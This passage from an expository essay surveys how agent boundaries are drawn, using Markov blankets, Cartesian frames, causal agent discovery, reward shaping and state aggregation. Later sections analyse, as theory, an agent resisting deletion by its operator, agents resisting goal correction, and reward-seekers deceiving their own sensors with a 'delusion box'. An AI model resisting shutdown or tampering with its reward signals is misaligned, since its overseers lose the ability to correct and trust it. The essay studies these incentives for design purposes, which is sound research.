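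Blankets also provide a way to sort objects into types. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* treats two objects as the same type if their blankets behave alike over time, since they have the same effect on their surroundings. Two thermostats with different circuits could therefore be the same type. The classification depends on the environment, because two thermostats that behave alike in an office might behave differently in a freezer.

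### Blankets in models and boundaries in nature

The *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses Markov blankets to define the boundary between an agent and its environment. Roughly, the theory treats any system that persists as if it were predicting what it senses. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that small systems can combine into larger ones with blankets of their own.

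*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) objects that this overextends a statistical tool. According to a summary by co-author Baltieri (2021), the paper distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are instruments for reasoning about a model, from "Friston blankets", a newer and seemingly realist use of blankets as the actual edges of agents. The distinction matters for the thermostat because deleting the heater from a diagram changes the circuit's blanket but not where the thermostat ends. Inferring a boundary in the world from a blanket in a diagram therefore requires a separate argument that the diagram has the right variables.

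*The empire strikes back* (2021), one reply, argues that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. That may answer the charge that the theory confuses two concepts, but it doesn't tell us which variables to put in the model, so the problem with the heater remains.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers a more promising reply, that the two uses lie on a continuum. A modeller can add features that matter for a particular kind of boundary, such as the processes by which a living thing produces itself. A cell builds and repairs its own membrane, so a modeller who includes this activity has a reason to draw the boundary at the membrane. A thermostat does not build or repair its casing, so the same reason does not apply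 there.

Researchers also dispute whether the blankets exist mathematically. Pearl's rule applies to diagrams without loops, but a thermostat is part of a loop, because the heater warms the air that the sensor measures. The early literature on the free energy principle assumed that a blanket would arise whenever the inside and outside had no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that this doesn't follow for systems that are out of equilibrium, and gives two counterexamples from standard models. The inference could fail for a thermostat, for example, if its circuit stores the average temperature over the past hour. That average would help predict how warm the walls are, even for someone who knows the current reading and whether the heater is on. The average and the walls' warmth both depend on earlier temperatures, which the present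 state of the blanket doesn't record.

According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), mathematicians have since proved that essentially all systems have Markov blankets, in an appropriate sense, as their number of dimensions grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning they don't completely seal off the inside. The paper suggests they may suit things such as candle flames, whose matter is constantly replaced. But if nearly every large system has a soft blanket, having one isn't enough to make something an agent.

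Some critics go further than Bruineberg and his co-authors. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets as a construct, they don't achieve what the theory's supporters want them to. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling the dispute between internalism and externalism over whether minds extend beyond the head.

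### An agent inside a simulated world

There is no gap between a model and nature if the world being studied consists entirely of known rules. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent inside such a world, which it calls a *universal-local environment*. The environment is universal because it can run any computer program, and local because every part follows the same rule and responds only to nearby parts.

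Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict its colour two steps ahead, you need to know its current colour and those of the 24 cells around it. Any finite region has a boundary in this sense, made up of the outside cells that help determine what happens inside.

An agent in this world is a pattern of cells with an input area, an output area and an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that if the input area is exactly the boundary of the internal state over some number of steps, the pattern is equivalent to an agent that has a memory and acts in a partly hidden environment. The line between agent and environment follows from the rules of this world, whereas it is an assumption in AIXI's formula.

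The condition is demanding because, for a robot, it requires everything that affects the memory to arrive through the inputs. A falling anvil reaches the memory chips through the casing, so the condition fails just when the robot most needs a model of what is happening to it. The theorem also doesn't distinguish agents from other things, since a patch of blank cells has a boundary too.

The internal state limits what the agent can do. Ten black-or-white cells have only 1,024 possible states, and some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond any agent with a finite internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such agents, called *interactivity*:

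$$I_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next *T* steps of inputs and outputs, first without access to its past and then with it. Repeating the same action forever scores low because it is simple, and random behaviour scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it. The score depends only on the inputs and outputs that cross the boundary, so an observer who moves the boundary may also change the agent's score.

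Since nobody can compute *K* in general, the team approximated it with prediction errors and tested agents that observed only their own actions. Agents with deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger networks did better. Agents with a common type of nonlinear network soon fell to low scores.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from an agent's options instead of its physical parts. A *Cartesian frame* over a set *W* of possible worlds has three components: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of the environment, and a function that returns a world for each combination. A small frame fits in a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. For the thermostat on a night that may be cold or mild, it could be:

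| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater off** | cold, off | mild, off |
| **Heater on** | cold, on | mild, on |
| **On only if cold** | cold, on | mild, off |
| **On only if mild** | cold, off | mild, on |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* derives inputs and outputs from such tables, using the example of an umbrella and rain. An agent *controls* a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The thermostat controls whether the heater is on. An agent *observes* a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. With all four rows, the thermostat observes whether the night is cold. If its sensor broke, it would lose the bottom two rows and could no longer observe this.

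An agent can't observe a fact that it controls. Suppose the thermostat could both control and observe the heater. Since it controls the heater, one row always leaves the heater on and another always leaves it off. Since it observes the heater, there must also be a row that copies the "off" row if the heater is on and the "on" row if the heater is off. In that row, the heater would be off if it was on and on if it was off, so the row can't exist. The mapmaker whose builders defy every map faces the same contradiction.

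Including more of the world in the agent therefore gives it more control and less to observe. If the agent includes both the thermostat and the weather, the table has four rows and one column, so the agent controls everything and can't make its choice depend on anything. If both belong to the environment, the table has one row and four columns, and the agent counts as observing everything only because it has no choices to adjust.

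Frames can also include worlds in which the agent doesn't work. If we add a column for a power cut, every row in that column leads to the same unheated room. The thermostat no longer controls whether the heater is on, though it can still ensure that, if there is power, the heater is on. AIXI has no comparable way to represent a world that continues without it.

The number of options the thermostat has also depends on the choice of units. If a coarser description of the world records only the weather, all four rows of the table become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as a single option, so in this ontology the same hardware has one option instead of four, and the thermostat has no choice to make.

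But this framework only describes what follows from a boundary that somebody has already chosen, so it doesn't determine which part is the agent. Swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the thermostat its environment, and the resulting frame is equally valid.

### A causal test for agents

An experiment could help with that choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

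The thermostat is a borderline case. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system passes the test, while the finished policy generally fails it if it can no longer learn.

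Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure. They separate each variable from its *mechanism*, the rule that determines how the variable responds to others. An experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether another mechanism changes in response.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. With probability 0.75 it moves in the direction it chooses, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, choosing right gets the mouse the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns this goes left, which shows that its movement is a decision.

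The procedure can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching that goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system if certain assumptions hold, including that every agent responds optimally to each change. One of these assumptions excludes agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot both try to satisfy the human's preferences, the procedure treats them as a single agent. The paper counts this as an error, but it might be the right answer for the robots that split an office floor between them because each counts the whole fleet as "I".

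The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Many learning systems have an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the procedure finds two agents, the actor, which tries to choose the actions the critic rates highest, and the critic, which tries to make its estimates accurate. In a coarser model, it finds one agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are correct, but a third, in which only the critic is an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

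### Moving the line on paper

Experimenters who train an agent also have to decide where it begins. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that learn to play video games from screen images. Programmers often shrink the images first to save computation. They can count this step as part of the environment, which then delivers small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives full-size ones.

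The choice changes the *optimal value function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect after each action if it acts optimally from then on. Jiang's simplest example has two equally common situations and one possible action. The action earns a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B, but the program predicts 0.5 for both.

If an early processing step makes the two situations look alike and we count that step as part of the environment, there is only one situation, worth 0.5 on average, and the program's prediction is exactly right. If we count the step as part of the agent, there are two situations, and the prediction is off by 0.5 in each. The program earns an average reward of 0.5 under either description, but a standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the first and only −0.5 under the second.

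Many learning algorithms behave the same under both descriptions. Fitted Q-iteration, the one Jiang studies in most detail, adjusts its predictions to match recorded rewards and its own estimates of future rewards. A situation affects the algorithm only through the predictions it makes there, and those are the same wherever a theorist draws the agent's boundary. The expected reward of any fixed policy is also the same.

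However, the *optimal* policy can change. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a robot takes one of two corridors and then guesses how a coin has landed, earning 1 for a correct guess. The coin lands heads 90% of the time after the left corridor and 50% after the right. The robot's camera feed is too blurred to show the coin, so its best plan is to go left and guess heads, which earns 0.9 on average.

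If we count the blurring as part of the agent, the environment supplies a sharp image. The optimal policy for that environment reads the coin and earns 1 in either corridor, so going left has no advantage. A robot with blurred vision that learned by copying this policy might go right and earn only 0.5. Jiang concludes that demonstrations by an optimal policy can be useless to a learner with a different boundary.

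Some algorithms do behave differently depending on where the boundary is drawn. In Monte Carlo tree search, the boundary determines what the planner's simulations contain. The planner repeatedly runs a simulation forward from the current state. If each run restores the simulator's entire memory, including its random number generator, the same "random" events happen every time, and the planner in effect foresees them. If each run restores only what the agent has observed, the events vary between runs.

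### When the line is in the agent's own model

An agent's self-boundary affects its behaviour for the same reason. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to reach for a can on a high shelf. It earns 1 for holding on to the can and loses 3 for dropping it. Its worn gripper holds on 70% of the time.

Two versions of the robot have the same hardware and rewards but different models. The first models gripping the can as an action, like any other movement of its body. It expects to earn 1, so it reaches for the can. The second models the action as only a signal to the gripper, and has to predict what the gripper will do. It expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it leaves the can alone.

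The first robot's model represents the grip as something the robot chooses, so it has no place for a belief about slipping, true or false. The important boundary is between what the robot treats as its choice and what it tries to predict, whether or not it calls the gripper part of itself.

If a robot instead learned the value of reaching directly from recorded rewards, it would learn to leave the can alone whichever way an engineer described its gripper, so the observer's boundary would make no difference. The self-boundary affects what the planning robots do because their predictions depend on it. But a change in reward can have as large an effect. If the penalty for dropping the can were 2 instead of 3, the second robot would reach for it too.

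*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent has to represent its own boundary and its relationship with the world to learn what its actions cause. If a can falls as a robot's arm swings past, for example, the robot needs to know where its arm was to tell whether it knocked the can over. The commentary concludes that the Markov blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", who in this case is the agent.

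Other agents raise the same problem. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies agents that learn together in a game with fixed rules. If one agent counts the others as part of its environment, that environment seems to change as they learn. Malenfant proved that, under certain conditions, a pattern common to an agent's successful attempts stays reliable for a minimum number of episodes. This minimum is inversely proportional to how fast the others learn. A robot that assumed its surroundings were fixed would eventually rely on habits that no longer worked.

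### Four commitments and the word "arbitrary"

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without making four commitments, which together form a *reference frame*:

- **A boundary around the system.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity.
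- **A reference for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions**, such as a set of causal variables. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the energy came from elsewhere.
- **A principle for picking out meaningful goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
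- **A standard for what counts as adapting.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule it follows stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. Their examples show that more than one frame is available for each property, and that the thermostat can be an agent in one frame and not in another. Showing that there is no good reason to prefer any of the frames would take a further argument. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a police officer has a good reason to measure it relative to the road.

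Once we know what a frame is for, some choices are clearly worse than others. If the purpose is to train a robot with a blurred camera, a boundary that gives it a sharp image produces useless demonstrations. If we want to find out what an actor and a critic are jointly trying to influence, we will get the wrong answer if our model leaves out the actor's decisions. Kenton and colleagues also give rules for choosing variables, such as that an experimenter must be able to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

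Different purposes can favour different boundaries around the same machine. An electrician who wants to predict the effect of rewiring a heater should treat the thermostat as a fixed device. Someone who wants to know why the manufacturer's next model works differently should include the designers within the boundary. *Physical AI* (2026) treats a robot's body as part of the agent's operational boundary, because the body shapes what the agent can sense and do. The reinforcement learning textbook that puts motors and skeleton in the environment draws the boundary according to what the controller can change at will. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the division between agent and environment as specific to each agent, whose environment may include gravity, the wind and other agents.

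Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should describe a system as an agent when it is useful to do so. Their argument supports the weaker conclusion that boundaries are relative to a purpose, which also fits Dennett's idea better than arbitrary boundaries would.

An agent with its own goal supplies a purpose for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another. The robot with the worn gripper does better by its own standard if it treats the grip as something to predict, whatever anyone else wants to know about it. The word "arbitrary" is easier to defend for a thermostat, because the purpose there comes from the observer, and nothing about the thermostat makes the electrician's question better than anyone else's.

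This standard fails when the goal refers to the boundary. For example, a robot with a second body might have the goal "I stay charged". It can't decide whether "I" covers one body or both by comparing how well each boundary serves its goal, because each boundary gives it a different goal.

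## Comparing a change of units with a change of reward

If moving the boundary of "I" gives a robot a different goal, we need a rule for telling a change of units from a change of reward before we can compare them. Under one workable rule, an edit to the reward function changes the numbers attached to states already in the agent's ontology, while an edit to the units changes the list of states, or what "I" refers to, and carries the old numbers over as directly as possible. We can then ask whether each edit changes the agent's choice, and how much the reward would have to change to have the same effect as the new units.

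### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

Some very large edits to a reward function, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, don't change an agent's behavior. If the can-collecting robot earns 10 per can and loses 30 per rescue, instead of 1 and 3, it still searches on a low battery only when the battery's chance of surviving the search is above 0.8. But if the penalty grows to 30 while the reward per can stays at 1, the threshold rises to about 0.97.

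Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a less obvious family of harmless edits, now called *potential-based shaping*. Designers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In this scheme the designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and then pays the agent for moving to a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one:

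$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s*′. *R* is the old reward, *R*′ is the new one, and γ is the discount factor.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this works. Along a path from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₜ, the new rewards add up to the old total plus γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), because each state in between adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. The agent's policy doesn't affect Φ(*s*₀), and γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) goes to zero as *t* grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

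A loop can still give a reward at every step. If γ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10, each step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, even for an agent that goes round in circles. But all policies collect the same extra discounted total of 10. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, shaping prevents a policy from gaining by looping, but it doesn't make loops worthless. The argument also assumes that the run continues. An agent that can end the run by dying may respond to a constant bonus or penalty, as AIXI did when every reward fell by 1.

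Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of edit except rescaling may change the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

A change of units can also leave an agent's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a robot tracks a hundred levels of charge, but searches at every level above 40 and recharges at the rest. It could replace the hundred levels with two and behave as before. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), grouping states by their best action gives the smallest set of states that preserves the best policy.

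### Small reward changes that reverse a choice

Other small edits to the reward change which behaviour is best. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four places to a goal. Each step along the row has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward along the row. A step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1, so a round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, one more round trip before finishing always increases the total reward, so the bicycle never reaches the goal.

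The best policy changes when the bonus passes 2. At 1.9, a round trip loses 0.1, so the best policy is to ride straight to the goal, but at 2.1 a round trip gains 0.1 and the best policy never gets there. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places avoid the problem because each step back then loses 3. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a learner for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

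*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) has a simpler example, in which an agent on a line earns *c* times its position *x*. The agent should go right if *c* is positive and left if *c* is negative, so even a small change in *c*, from 0.01 to −0.01, reverses every move. Even a large change of units, such as replacing metres with centimetres or dividing each position into ten smaller ones, would not change the direction in which it should go.

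Reversals like this happen when two options are nearly tied. Xu (2025) analyses them in *The Policy Cliff*, a study of how language models learn from rewards. If no single reward changes by more than ε, then no action's long-run value under the best policy changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that limit is 0.1, so an action that leads its rivals by more than 0.2 will stay ahead. If two actions are exactly tied, even a tiny change in reward can put either one behind. Xu also proves that rewarding some randomness in the agent's choices makes its behaviour change gradually rather than abruptly, although the agent then takes the worse action some of the time.

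A reversed choice is therefore weak evidence that the edit behind it was powerful, because the agent may have been close to a tie.

### Two states that need opposite actions

Sometimes no change of reward can have the same effect as a change of units. Suppose cans fall to a robot's left or right equally often, and the robot has one chance to reach for each can. Its camera shows which side the can is on, but its world model has a single state for both cases, "a can has fallen", and the robot chooses its action from that state alone.

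Let *p* be the probability that the robot reaches left. Its average score, in cans per attempt, is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The score is 0.5 under every reward function, because a designer who changes the rewards for reaching left or right in the merged state can change only *p*, which cancels out. If the robot's model instead has separate states for "can on the left" and "can on the right", with the same reward of 1 for each can, the robot reaches to the correct side every time and scores 1.

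Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula that covers less clear-cut cases. Suppose an agent bets on one of two options whose chances of success add up to 1. Its *regret* is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best:

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

Here *w* is the probability that the agent picks the worse option, and *m* is how far the better option's chance of success is above one half. An agent that merges two equally likely states with opposite best bets has an average *w* of one half, whatever it does. If the better bet succeeds 70% of the time in each state, *m* is 0.2 and the regret is about 0.29, because the agent succeeds 50% of the time instead of 70%. To do well on such bets, an agent must therefore distinguish the states. Nayebi points out that an agent need not distinguish states that its goals never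 test.

Whether changing the reward affects the robot's score more than separating its merged state depends on how the cans are split between left and right. If 90% of the cans fall on the left, the robot with one merged state scores 0.9 when its reward favours reaching left and 0.1 when its reward favours reaching right. Changing the reward can therefore move its score by 0.8, while separate states would add only 0.1 to its best score. The two effects are equal when two-thirds of the cans fall on one side.

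A change of reward can also have a larger effect when the robot has separate states for left and right. If a designer reverses this robot's reward, so that it earns 1 for reaching the wrong way, its score falls from 1 to 0. When there are equal numbers of cans on each side, that drop is twice the robot's gain from the change of units.

Merging two states can also affect a choice the agent makes elsewhere. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes an agent that can see which of two doors it is standing at. One leads to a treasure and the other to a tiger, but both rooms are dark, and the agent's model treats them as one state. If the agent always enters, averaging over the two rooms gives both doors the same value, so it has no reason to prefer the treasure door even though it has the information it needs to do so. A small reward for entering that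 door would fix this without any change of units.

Averages can even favour the wrong action when the same action is best in every merged state. Suppose searching finds a can 90% of the time in a quiet office and 30% of the time in a busy one, while waiting brings a can 80% of the time in a quiet office and 20% in a busy one. Searching is better in both, but three-quarters of the robot's past searches took place when the office was busy, and three-quarters of its waiting when it was quiet. If its model merges the two states, its recorded success rate is 45% for searching and 65% for waiting, so it waits. Either separating the states or adding a bonus of slightly more than 0.2 for searching would correct this.

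Hutter (2014) proved in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that an agent can safely merge situations if, roughly, each action is worth the same in all of them. In the robot's two situations, the same action is best, but the actions' values differ.

### A process or its weights

The unit that an agent calls "I" can also merge states. Suppose the agent is a running neural network that an operator is about to delete, and another machine holds a copy of its learned numbers, called *weights*. The agent values its own existence at 1. It can resist deletion, which works but carries a penalty of 0.1, or allow it, which brings a reward of 0.2.

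If the agent counts itself as "this process", it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by resisting the deletion and 0.2 by allowing it, so it resists. If it counts itself as "these weights", it exists either way. It still gets 0.9 by resisting, but it now gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 by allowing the deletion, so it doesn't resist.

A designer could also get the agent that counts itself as a process to allow the deletion by lowering the value it places on existence from 1 to below 0.3. The threshold would be the same if the value started at 100. The agent that counts itself as the weights allows the deletion however highly it values existence, because it expects to go on existing.

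The agent does need to be confident that the backup will survive. If it survives with probability *k*, allowing the deletion is worth *k* + 0.2, which is more than 0.9 only if *k* is above 0.7. If existence were worth 100, *k* would have to be above 0.997.

The designer also has to decide what the agent values under the new unit. The calculation assumes that the agent wants its weights to exist somewhere. If the copy were also running and the agent instead valued each running copy at 1, resisting would be worth 1.9 and allowing the deletion 1.2, so it would resist after all.

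Lowering the value of existence has a side effect, which shows up when there is no backup:

| What "I" refers to | Value of existence | A copy exists | No copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| This process | 1 | Resists | Resists |
| This process | 0.25 | Allows | Allows |
| These weights | 1 | Allows | Resists |

No value of existence makes the agent in the upper rows behave like the one in the bottom row, because the upper agent's reward has a single entry for "I no longer exist", which covers deletion both with and without a backup. Having a single state for cans on the left and cans on the right causes the same problem.

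However, the agent's model may already contain the copy as an object in the outside world. A designer could then give the agent a reward slightly above 0.7 for the state "this process is gone but a copy exists", and it would make both choices in the bottom row. The example is good evidence that what "I" refers to can matter more than the weight an agent puts on survival, but weaker evidence that it matters more than every possible edit to the reward.

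### Agents that can edit their own goals

An agent's picture of its future self also affects whether it will change its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that choose both an ordinary action and their next utility function at each step. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

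Suppose the program discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Honest play earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. A program that no longer cared about chess would earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, or 1 in total. Everitt and his co-authors compared three kinds of agent, which would score the options as follows:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | How it expects to act later | Value of changing its goal | Value of keeping its goal |
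|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | As it does now | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | As it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current one | As its future self would | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that a new utility function will change how it plays, so it may make the change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it sees that its future self would lose at chess if it changed its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. They note that designers who assume a dualistic agent typically end up with an ignorant one.

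The ignorant and realistic agents give the cleanest comparison because they have the same goal and differ only in how they predict their own behaviour. The hedonistic agent judges the future with a different utility function from the realistic agent's, and this difference is hard to classify as a change of units.

A change of reward could also keep the ignorant agent safe. The agent is exactly indifferent to changing its goal, so any penalty for self-modification, however small, would stop it from doing so. Everitt and colleagues prefer not to rely on such penalties because some modifications are useful, such as one that makes the program faster. A realistic agent can tell useful modifications from harmful ones by their consequences, but it will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer explores.

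The proof that realistic agents are safe assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens if they make small mistakes. An agent may accept options that are worse than the best by up to ε. Because it discounts the future, a modification that does great harm much later can look like a loss of less than ε today. After *t* steps, the most it can lose is:

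$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, this limit is about 0.03 after ten steps and 1.7 after fifty. After 67 steps it reaches 10, the most the agent could have gained.

Tětek and colleagues also derived limits on the losses of agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. Neither limit grows with time. With the same numbers, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs about its environment causes a loss of at most about 1.65. This difference doesn't show that an agent's model matters more than its reward, because an error of 0.01 in a probability and an error of 0.01 in a utility are equal only in number. All of these limits are for worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that typical agents would do so badly.

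### The delusion box

A realistic agent that refuses to edit its goal may still tamper with the information its goal depends on. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a *delusion box*, an imaginary device between the world and the agent's sensors. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents based on AIXI that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. One seeks reward, one seeks a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations, and one seeks knowledge. Ring and Orseau argue that all but the knowledge-seeker will use the box. The reward-seeker sets its reward to 1, the goal-seeker shows itself the observations that satisfy its goal, and the predictor feeds itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker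 has no reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it programmed itself.

The reward-seeker starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the box guarantees a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that:

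$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5, that happens by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeker with a box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code. They show in a simplified case that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. So an agent can come to care only about survival even when survival is not part of its reward function.

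The four agents share the same kind of world model, so the contrast between them is evidence that goals matter. Replacing the goal of reward with the goal of knowledge keeps an agent out of the box, even though its ontology stays the same.

Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world. This changes what the goal refers to, which removes the incentive to use the delusion box. The model then has to be accurate, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

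Rescaling the reward would not help, because the reward-seeker can always program the box to show the highest value on the new scale.

### Copying a change of units with a finer reward

The most serious objection to the claim that units can matter more than rewards is that a sufficiently detailed reward can reproduce the effect of any change of units. Everitt and colleagues show that, for any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent's latest action is the one the policy would choose after the preceding history, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for this utility function, even if a change of units originally produced it.

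This construction uses the agent's entire history, whereas rewards usually depend only on the current state and action, or also on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no such reward can express certain tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state consists only of the agent's position.

A smaller task of this kind shows why. A robot passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Suppose a reward makes both left-right and right-left optimal. Together, these routes include a left turn and a right turn at each junction. Left-left and right-right together include the same turns, so the two pairs must have the same total reward. Since neither left-left nor right-right can have a higher reward than the optimal routes, both must have the same reward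 as them. Any reward that makes the two acceptable routes optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too.

Abel and colleagues checked how common this is by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets for which no reward made exactly those policies optimal.

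The robot at the junctions can solve its problem if its state also records which way it turned last. A reward of 1 for turning the other way then picks out the two acceptable routes. But adding that record to the state is a change of units, and the reward works only after that change. Similarly, we can write down a reward for "reach left if the can is on the left", but it can't help a robot whose model has only one state for fallen cans.

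The objection is much stronger against the survival example, where the agent may already have a state for "deleted, but a copy exists". Rewarding the agent for that state changes its behaviour exactly as the new meaning of "I" did. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, too, a modest bonus for cooperating had the same effect as a different self-model.

For agents like these, the change of units may still be the simpler edit. An agent whose situation includes twenty independent yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, and a reward that reproduces a new policy may need a separate number for many of them. Such a reward may also fail to carry over to new environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Cutting the value of existence to 0.25 led to the intended choice when there was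 a backup but the wrong choice when there wasn't. The agent that identified with its weights chose correctly in both cases.

The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form than its usual wording. A change of units can do more than any change of reward if the agent's existing states merge situations that require different actions. If the agent already has the states it needs, some reward can produce the same behaviour, and a reward can also do things that units can't. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, however it divides up the world and whatever it calls "I".

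## The proposal that goals are predictions about oneself

Comparing a change of units with a change of reward assumes that an agent keeps its goal and its self-model separate, so a designer can edit one without changing the other. Some researchers think an agent's goals can instead be among the predictions it makes about itself. For a robot, having the goal of being charged by evening would mean predicting that it will be charged by evening and acting to make the prediction true. Editing such a robot's self-model also edits its goals, and the robot may have no separate reward function.

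### Preferences written as expectations

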